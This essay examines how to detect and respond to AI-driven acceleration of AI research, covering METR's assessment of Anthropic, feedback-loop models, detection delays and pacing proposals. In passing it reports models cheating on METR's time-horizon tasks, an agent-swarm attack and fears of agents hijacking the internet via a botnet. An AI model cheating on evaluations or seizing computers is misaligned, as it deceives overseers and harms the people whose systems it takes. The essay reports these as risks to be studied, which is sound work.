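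Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff estimated the gain at about four times with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, about six times with Mythos 5, and about 12 times in October with the best internal model. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up.

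### An outside look at one company

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw information about training and computing power, saw test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

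The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that the reason isn't faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but says this number is very uncertain.

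METR's estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with what Anthropic said in August, because Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the past. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then make progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure is somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.

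The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's research threshold, which the company set in advance at double the pace of 2018–2024. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, judging from METR's report and Anthropic's policy (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch believes, then twice the pace of 2024 and 2025 is well over twice the average pace of the earlier years. But if only the part of the speedup that AI caused counts, it is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and informed people can disagree about it.

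Time spent waiting for computers could explain why staff feel 12 times as productive while the company moves only twice as fast. If half the time a research project takes is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish running, making the staff 12 times as fast makes the project only 1.85 times as fast. METR didn't find signs of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

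The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

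### What outsiders could see

Someone without METR's access would have found it hard to reach the same conclusion. On Epoch's index, the best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 Epoch gives for the trend since 2024. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Only the scores of the unreleased models rule out that reading.

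Secrecy may not be the whole explanation. A company that starts behind the leader can speed up for a while as it catches up, even if the best score in the industry keeps rising at the same rate.

In the spring, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was too early to tell. Mythos looked impressive, but it was a single data point and might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic's revenue was accelerating, but it had just caught up with OpenAI's, and its growth might slow to the industry's pace. Researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR could later reject training compute as the cause for Anthropic, but only with the company's internal data.

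The main readings are hard to combine because each has a different basis for comparison.

| Reading | Measured by | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | February 2026 | From under 1% to 26% in August |
| Speed of research | Anthropic | The same research without AI | Significantly faster, but not yet believed to be twice as fast in August |
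| Spending on coding agents | OpenAI | February 2026 | From near $0 to about $600 a day per researcher in August |
| Personal productivity | Anthropic's staff, mostly in informal polls | Working without AI | About 12 times in October |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, including unreleased models | METR, from Anthropic's data | Before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Growth of the best public score | Epoch | The trend since 2024 | About 16 points a year, against 14 or 15 |

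### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Progress can speed up once and then settle at the new pace, so an acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more people, computers or other outside inputs. They try to estimate whether AI research has reached that point.

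Their condition multiplies three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort are both growing threefold a year, so the return is 1. It plays the same role as the feedback strength *r* in the threshold calculation. The second quantity is how much a better model increases research effort, and it is the only one of the three that nobody has measured well. The third is how much better models get when algorithms become more efficient. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index.

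Tripling the effort triples the efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if those seven extra points make research at least three times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and even that falls short of 15% per point, which would have made research more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

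This is the best available estimate of the feedback, but it depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that overall software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the requirement is higher. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

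The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. In METR's study, the personal speedup that staff reported doubled from about six times with Mythos 5 to about 12 times with the newest internal model. If research productivity had also doubled, and the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart, the feedback between them would have passed the threshold. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, and personal speed isn't the same as research output.

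The estimate also leaves out economic loops such as the one Altman describes, in which AI earns money that pays for more data centres. In the fuller version of the condition, the strengths of the research and economic loops must add up to more than 1. At 9% a point, the research loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute a little over 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated these loops, which they expect to be slower.

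Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow or short. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI is better at some parts of research than others. They also think AI could become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, including optimising its own algorithms, without improving as fast at other work in the economy. METR sees the same weakness in Anthropic's index.

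### When self-amplification is invisible

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets a similar threshold from a model with a time delay. He compares the feedback to an epidemic, in which a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. His reproduction number is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*,

where *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones later. If it is below 1, the effect fades.

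This formula doesn't include the general pace of research. A company can progress fast by spending more on people and computers while *R* stays below 1, and a company with *R* above 1 can progress slowly. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, so nobody can tell whether it is happening from the slope of a benchmark chart alone.

How soon a takeoff becomes visible depends on how far *R* is above 1. Suppose that, without feedback, a small extra gain would shrink to about 37% of its size in a year as research got harder, and that an improvement takes six months to produce a better research tool. If *R* is 1.1, an extra gain takes almost 11 years to double. If *R* is 2, it takes about 16 months. Spending more on research shortens these times, but only to a limit, which is about 3.6 years when *R* is 1.1 and the delay is six months.

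Studying one company at a time can also miss the feedback. If two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each also learns from the other's work with a transfer strength of 0.4, the *R* of the pair is 1.1. Together they have a self-amplifying loop that neither company's internal data on its own research would show.

### Why the time horizon chart can't settle the matter

Outsiders have relied heavily on METR's time horizons, but their estimated growth rate depends on the start date. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If progress has sped up, a long window mixes the old pace with the new one. A short window avoids this but contains fewer models, so one or two unusual results can change the estimate.

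Going from 16 hours to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, takes five doublings. That would take about 15 months at the fastest of the three rates, 22 months at the middle one and 32 months at the slowest. In September, according to Exame, a paper by more than 20 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. The true value could be 20 hours or 100, so this result can't show whether the trend has changed. Longer tasks would help, but to establish that a task takes a month, a skilled person would have to spend a month on it.

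Cheating has also made the results harder to interpret. In June METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The choice to count a cheating run as a failure, a success or no result is partly a matter of convention, so a change in how often models cheat could look like a change in their ability.

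### How long a change takes to appear

Even with perfect tasks, a change in the trend would take time to stand out from the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months and then starts doubling every 4 months. Suppose also that one frontier model comes out every 3 months, and that results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, so a model often scores half or twice what the trend predicts.

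After *t* months the new trend is *t*/4 − *t*/7 = 3*t*/28 doublings above the old one. At the first new model the gap is about a third of a doubling, much less than the scatter. An observer who knows the old trend and the day of the change can fit a line to the new results, starting from that day. The extra slope is 3/28, or about 0.107 doublings a month. After *n* models, its standard error is *s*/√(3² + 6² + … + (3*n*)²), where *s* is the scatter. Dividing the extra slope by its standard error shows how clearly the change stands out, and a ratio of two is a common minimum.

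| Models since the change | Months | Gap between the trends, in doublings | Standard errors, scatter of one doubling | Standard errors, scatter of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

On average, the change passes two standard errors only with the fifth model, 15 months after it happened. By then the time horizon has doubled nearly four times at the new pace and is about 13 times as long as on the day of the change. With half the scatter, three models and 9 months are enough on average. With the larger scatter, chance would still hide the change after five models about one time in three.

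Real observers usually know less than this. If they don't know what level the new trend started from, perhaps because the first new model also brought a sudden jump, they need eight models. That takes two years, or six doublings.

A sharper change can be detected sooner, but not after many fewer doublings. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 2, two models would be enough to detect the change with the larger scatter. That would take only six months, but AI would have gone through three doublings by then. Someone who needs a fixed number of months to respond should therefore worry most about the fastest takeoffs, even though these are the easiest to recognise.

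METR's first report on the time horizon, in 2025, suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. A later update confirmed the faster trend, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but that was well over a year after the change.

Anthropic's acceleration took about as long to establish. METR dates its start to October 2025. In July 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that the company could see acceleration throughout the organisation but had no measure of it, according to the blog of Kilo, a software company. The September report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and a later report on Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR's estimate came in November, 13 months after the acceleration began. METR published it a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, so very little of the delay was due to writing it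 up.

If METR picked October 2025 as the dividing line after looking at the scores, the real uncertainty is wider than its interval, because almost any noisy series seems to speed up at some date.

### Recessions, and how to shorten the delay

Economists have long faced this problem. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private organisation that dates American recessions, announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. By then, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed. The bureau waits on purpose, because early statistics often change and it doesn't want to withdraw a date. When the economy shrank abruptly in early 2020, the bureau took only about four months to announce a recession.

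Economists have far better data than AI researchers do, because statisticians count jobs the same way every month and no single company can withhold the figures. A year's delay in identifying a recession also matters less than a year's delay in identifying a takeoff, when the economy could double in size several times within that year.

Testing AI models more often would shorten the delay. In the example above, monthly tests would reveal the change after 10 months, compared with 15 for quarterly tests. If the scatter were also halved, monthly tests would reveal it after six. The gain would be smaller in practice, because successive versions of a model tend to share the same quirks. Only the companies can test unreleased models this often, so outsiders would need regular access like METR's, with fewer redactions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also argues that public benchmarks can't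 show how much AI contributes to AI development.

Measuring the feedback directly, without waiting for its effect on test scores, would also help. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. The most informative test would be to give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers to estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

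METR has also tried a direct measure that compares what progress costs when AI does the research and when people do. It uses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants have made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. METR then tested whether six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, could improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test has no upper limit in hours, and it could show that AI research has become cheaper than human research before overall progress speeds up. But it covers only one kind of research, whose results are easy to check, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

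The remaining way to notice a change sooner is to accept more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for recessions: one has probably begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the past year. The rule would have signaled a recession by the spring of 2008, many months before the official announcement. It also signaled one in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. In the AI example, an observer who acted at one standard error instead of two would typically notice the change after 9 months instead of 15. But if nothing had changed, each check would have about a one-in-six chance of a false alarm, compared with about one in 44 at two standard errors.

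## Planning when the timing is uncertain

Whether a one-in-six chance of a false alarm is too high depends on how people plan to respond. Rechecking the figures costs very little, but closing every large data centre for a year would cost an enormous amount. Some plans also depend more than others on knowing the timing.

Some plans depend on when a takeoff happens. Suppose a government wants to build a secure data centre that takes four years to finish and will be out of date after ten. The centre would help only if a takeoff came in the six years between, so the government needs a forecast that is right to within a few years. *AI 2027* moved its date for automated programming by about three years within a year, and a change of that size could easily alter the government's decision.

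Other plans need a trigger. For example, a company can agree to stop using a new model for research once an outside body finds that the model has passed a threshold. This doesn't require forecasting when the model will pass the threshold, but the outside body has to notice soon enough when it does.

Some plans are worth carrying out whenever a takeoff comes, and even if it never does. One is fixing security flaws that would let thieves copy a model. Anthropic has been improving its security and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

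### When it is safe to wait for an alarm

A plan with a trigger works only if people have time both to notice and to act:

detection delay + lead time < window

The window is the time between when the threshold is crossed and when action no longer helps. Suppose it takes 9 months of data to detect an acceleration reliably, as in the earlier example with less noisy results, and a government then needs 6 months to put a safeguard in place. The safeguard is then ready 15 months after the threshold is crossed, which is 9 months early if the window is 24 months but 3 months late if it is 12. In the 12-month case, people learn of the acceleration with only 3 months left to act.

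To make the 12-month window long enough, they would have to cut the detection delay to under 6 months or the lead time to under 3 months. They could also lengthen the window by choosing a threshold that AI crosses earlier, but this would cause more false alarms because more companies would cross it without a takeoff following.

Some well-informed people fear that there is little time to respond. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the attack on Hugging Face in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one person's judgment, but if he is right, a response that takes 15 months is too slow.

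Six months is also optimistic for passing a law. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Their slowness is partly why he wants companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators work, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

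Slowing AI progress helps meet the condition, but less than it may seem, because evidence might also build up more slowly. At half the speed, a 12-month window becomes 24 months, but the detection delay might also double, from 9 months to 18. With the unchanged 6 months of lead time, the total would be 24 months, which would just fit within the window.

Nobody knows how long the window is, so the condition gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If every length from 6 to 24 months is equally likely, a response that takes 15 months has a 50% chance of finishing in time. To raise the chance to 90%, the whole response would have to take less than 8 months.

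### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose that acting now means losing 1 unit but prevents the harm, that missing a takeoff means losing 100, and that the chance of a takeoff in the coming period is 5%. Someone who waits loses nothing if no takeoff comes. If one comes and the alarm sounds in time, they act then and lose 1. If the alarm sounds too late, they lose 100.

If the alarm has a 50% chance of coming in time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100), or about 2.5, so acting now is better. If the chance is 90%, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 0.55, and waiting is better. The two options are equal at about 81%.

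People disagree about every one of these inputs, and modest changes can reverse the answer. Acting now costs 1 in every row below.

| Chance of takeoff | Cost of missing it | Cost of waiting, alarm in time 50% of the time | Cost of waiting, alarm in time 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2.53 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 100 | 10.10 | 2.18 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

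Two people could agree about how well METR measures AI progress and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about how likely a takeoff is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should wait for an alarm, even a poor one, while someone who thinks it is 20% should act without waiting, even if the alarm is good.

False alarms increase the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the alarm sounds 20% of the time when no takeoff is coming, and each response carries a loss of 1. This adds 0.19 to the expected loss from waiting, bringing it to about 0.74 at 90% reliability. Suppose a false alarm also makes people slower to respond next time, so their chance of acting in time falls from 90% to 50% for one period. This adds about 0.38 more, bringing the total to 1.11, slightly more than the expected loss from acting.

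But acting now can damage credibility. In this example, there is a 95% chance that no takeoff follows, and many people will then think the precaution was a waste. If they refuse to fund the next one, acting early will have cost more than 1.

The calculation also assumes that the precaution works. If it prevents the harm only half the time, acting now has an expected loss of 3.5, compared with about 3.8 for waiting for an alarm that has a 50% chance of coming in time. This reduces the advantage of acting from about 1.5 to about 0.3. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 proposals for a pause. He thinks the extra time would have been of little use, because studying alignment in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

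Another option is to prepare to act quickly, which takes fewer resources than acting in full. If spending 0.1 on preparation raises the chance of acting in time from 50% to 90%, the expected total is about 0.65, which is better than either acting now or waiting unprepared.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used the name "if-then commitments" in 2024 for promises that apply only once AI reaches a stated ability. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, the company will not release it without certain safeguards. People who expect that ability soon and people who never expect it can both accept the promise, because it requires almost nothing until the condition is met.

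This only works if the company keeps its promise even when doing so hurts its business. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. This is reasonable, and it implies that the old pledge offered less protection than it seemed to, because a pause by one company might not prevent a takeoff. But the new condition also makes an alarm less likely to lead to a pause. Suppose the alarm comes in time 90% of the time, and Anthropic has a significant lead half the time. Then, if nobody else acts, the alarm leads to a timely pause only 45% of the time, and the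 expected loss from waiting rises from 0.55 to about 2.8.

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for research. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish, within weeks, an analysis of where it stands against its policy. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. So Anthropic slowed down after dropping its pledge to pause, but it chose the length of the delay itself and could have chosen none.

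In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also makes a new if-then promise. He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a belief held by the company's leaders, so outsiders can't check when it is met, and the leaders have strong reasons not to form that belief.

### A contract that depended on "AGI"

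The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows the problem with making a commitment depend on a vaguely defined term. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It didn't say how to measure "most", or who would have to pay for the systems' work before it counted.

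The vagueness mattered because a great deal of money depended on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off from its best models by declaring AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits, but profits are a poor sign of general intelligence, since a company could earn that much from a good search engine or lose money on a machine that outperforms every human.

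In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI. OpenAI would still stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI.

A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to define AGI. They would have had to decide whether it must do physical work, and whether a system that proves new theorems but can't learn on the job qualifies. Panels with different members might have reached different verdicts on the same system.

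Under an April 2026 amendment, OpenAI will pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032. The companies had tried using a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel before they settled on fixed dates.

This was a sensible solution for a revenue share, because the parties mainly wanted to know what they would owe. It wouldn't work for most safety rules, because a rule that takes effect in 2030 is too late if the danger comes in 2028. The people who write safety rules have to do the harder work of defining what they are watching for.

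### Preparing the brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, is mostly about lead time. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. One such tool might let one country check that another has really stopped a large training run. It could take years to develop, and if nobody starts until there is a warning, the lead time includes all of those years.

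*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) describes the letter as urging the government to slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) more accurately describes it as a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. That distinction probably explains why the letter attracted so many signatures (1,224 by the time Mowshowitz wrote).

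The signatories didn't agree about slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

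Dawn Song of Meta argued that nobody can reliably build these capabilities during a crisis (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*). This is the reasoning behind the option listed at 0.65 above. Its weakness is that everyone would have to accept a tool for slowing everyone down. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

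Since October, companies have mainly announced measures they could take alone, and they have kept releasing models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new ones by 19 November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). According to Punto Informatico, a federal law may be more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Even if Congress passed one by the end of 2027, more than a year would have gone by since Amodei's second essay, not counting any time for detection.

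### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for that step, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its staff.

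Evaluators inside a company can shorten the detection delay because they see models before the public does. They can also check whether the company is keeping its promises. Without such checks, no company can trust its rivals to slow down. An outside review of documents is slower. METR's review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report is dated 8 May, about three months after the report.

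Anthropic has begun to do what it promised. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October. McCandlish says the access is separate from METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, which started earlier.

Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished models and training data. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

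In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators won't have the same access as an employee. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

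Four months is also shorter than a nine-month detection delay. Apollo will mainly look for signs that models are working against their developers, and may well find those within four months. But a team that wanted to see whether research was accelerating would need a longer stay or the company's older records, which METR had at Anthropic.

### A speed limit that needs no alarm

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies, which would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies would also have to wait,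 possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

The waiting period is the most interesting of these for timing. It applies to every powerful new model, so it takes effect even if nobody has recognised a takeoff. It also slows a fast loop more than a slow one. Adding two weeks to each generation of models hardly matters if a generation takes a year, but halves the pace if it takes two weeks.

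Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which The Straits Times reports could grow. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every five or six weeks. If each model takes six weeks and can't be started until the one before is available, an extra 14 days per model cuts the pace by a quarter. The real effect will probably be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

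A fixed wait also removes the critical time, because every turn of the loop then takes at least that long. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 turns a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. If each turn doubled the efficiency of AI software, 26 turns would make it about 67 million times as efficient, and four turns would make it 16 times as efficient. So a 14-day wait would prevent infinite growth in a finite time but not an intelligence explosion, while a 90-day wait would limit growth much more. Either limit would be weaker if each turn more than doubled efficiency, or if a rival didn't wait.

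### Preparing for what comes after

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, a research organisation, 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what people should do now if AI might soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months. But diplomats would not negotiate ten times as fast. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and if a similar treaty took that long, the decade would be over long before it was ready.

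MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some of these problems to superintelligent advisers. But other decisions will come before those advisers exist, or will be much harder to make by then. They discuss the ownership of resources in space, the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious, and ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Countries may find it easier to agree on rules for space, for example, while none of them knows which will be ahead.

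For these problems, the waiting condition favours starting early even if a takeoff is unlikely to come soon. A treaty may take ten or twenty years, longer than almost any plausible window. The work also demands little compared with slowing AI development. But people who start early may prepare for the wrong problems. In 1925, for example, nobody could have drafted sensible rules for nuclear weapons or the internet.

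MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper doesn't commit anyone to anything, so it contains no promises to check. Most proposals since October deal with an earlier stage, the development of the AI systems themselves. None of Amodei's five principles covers space or conscious machines.

### The case against acting early

Early restrictions on AI can lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean many people die of diseases they would otherwise have survived. He still argues for slower progress because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the 1 in "acting costs 1" in the calculation above could represent very large losses.

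Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an objection to a unilateral pause, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone. Others find Amodei's plan far too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban would not depend on a forecast, but legislators would still have to define "superintelligent".

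Companies can also game a threshold once they know where it is, sometimes without saying anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, but only the higher figure would cross a threshold of 2.

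A company can also improve in ways the chosen measure doesn't cover. In November OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity and proposed using it as a measure for pacing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, and two companies could compare it without revealing their methods. But a limit on perplexity wouldn't restrict later training, which can make a model much better at research while its text prediction stays the same.

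Written reports can have the same problem. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy.

The people who announce that the moment has come may profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's progress could protect whoever is ahead. Amodei published his second essay eleven days after the date set for Anthropic's stock market debut.

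The two proposals that Anthropic has adopted, evaluators and a waiting period, require some sacrifice from the company, so pure self-interest is a less convincing explanation. But Anthropic also decides what the public may read about its own acceleration, and its redactions in METR's report would suit a company that wanted to protect its lead, even if its stated reason for them is good.
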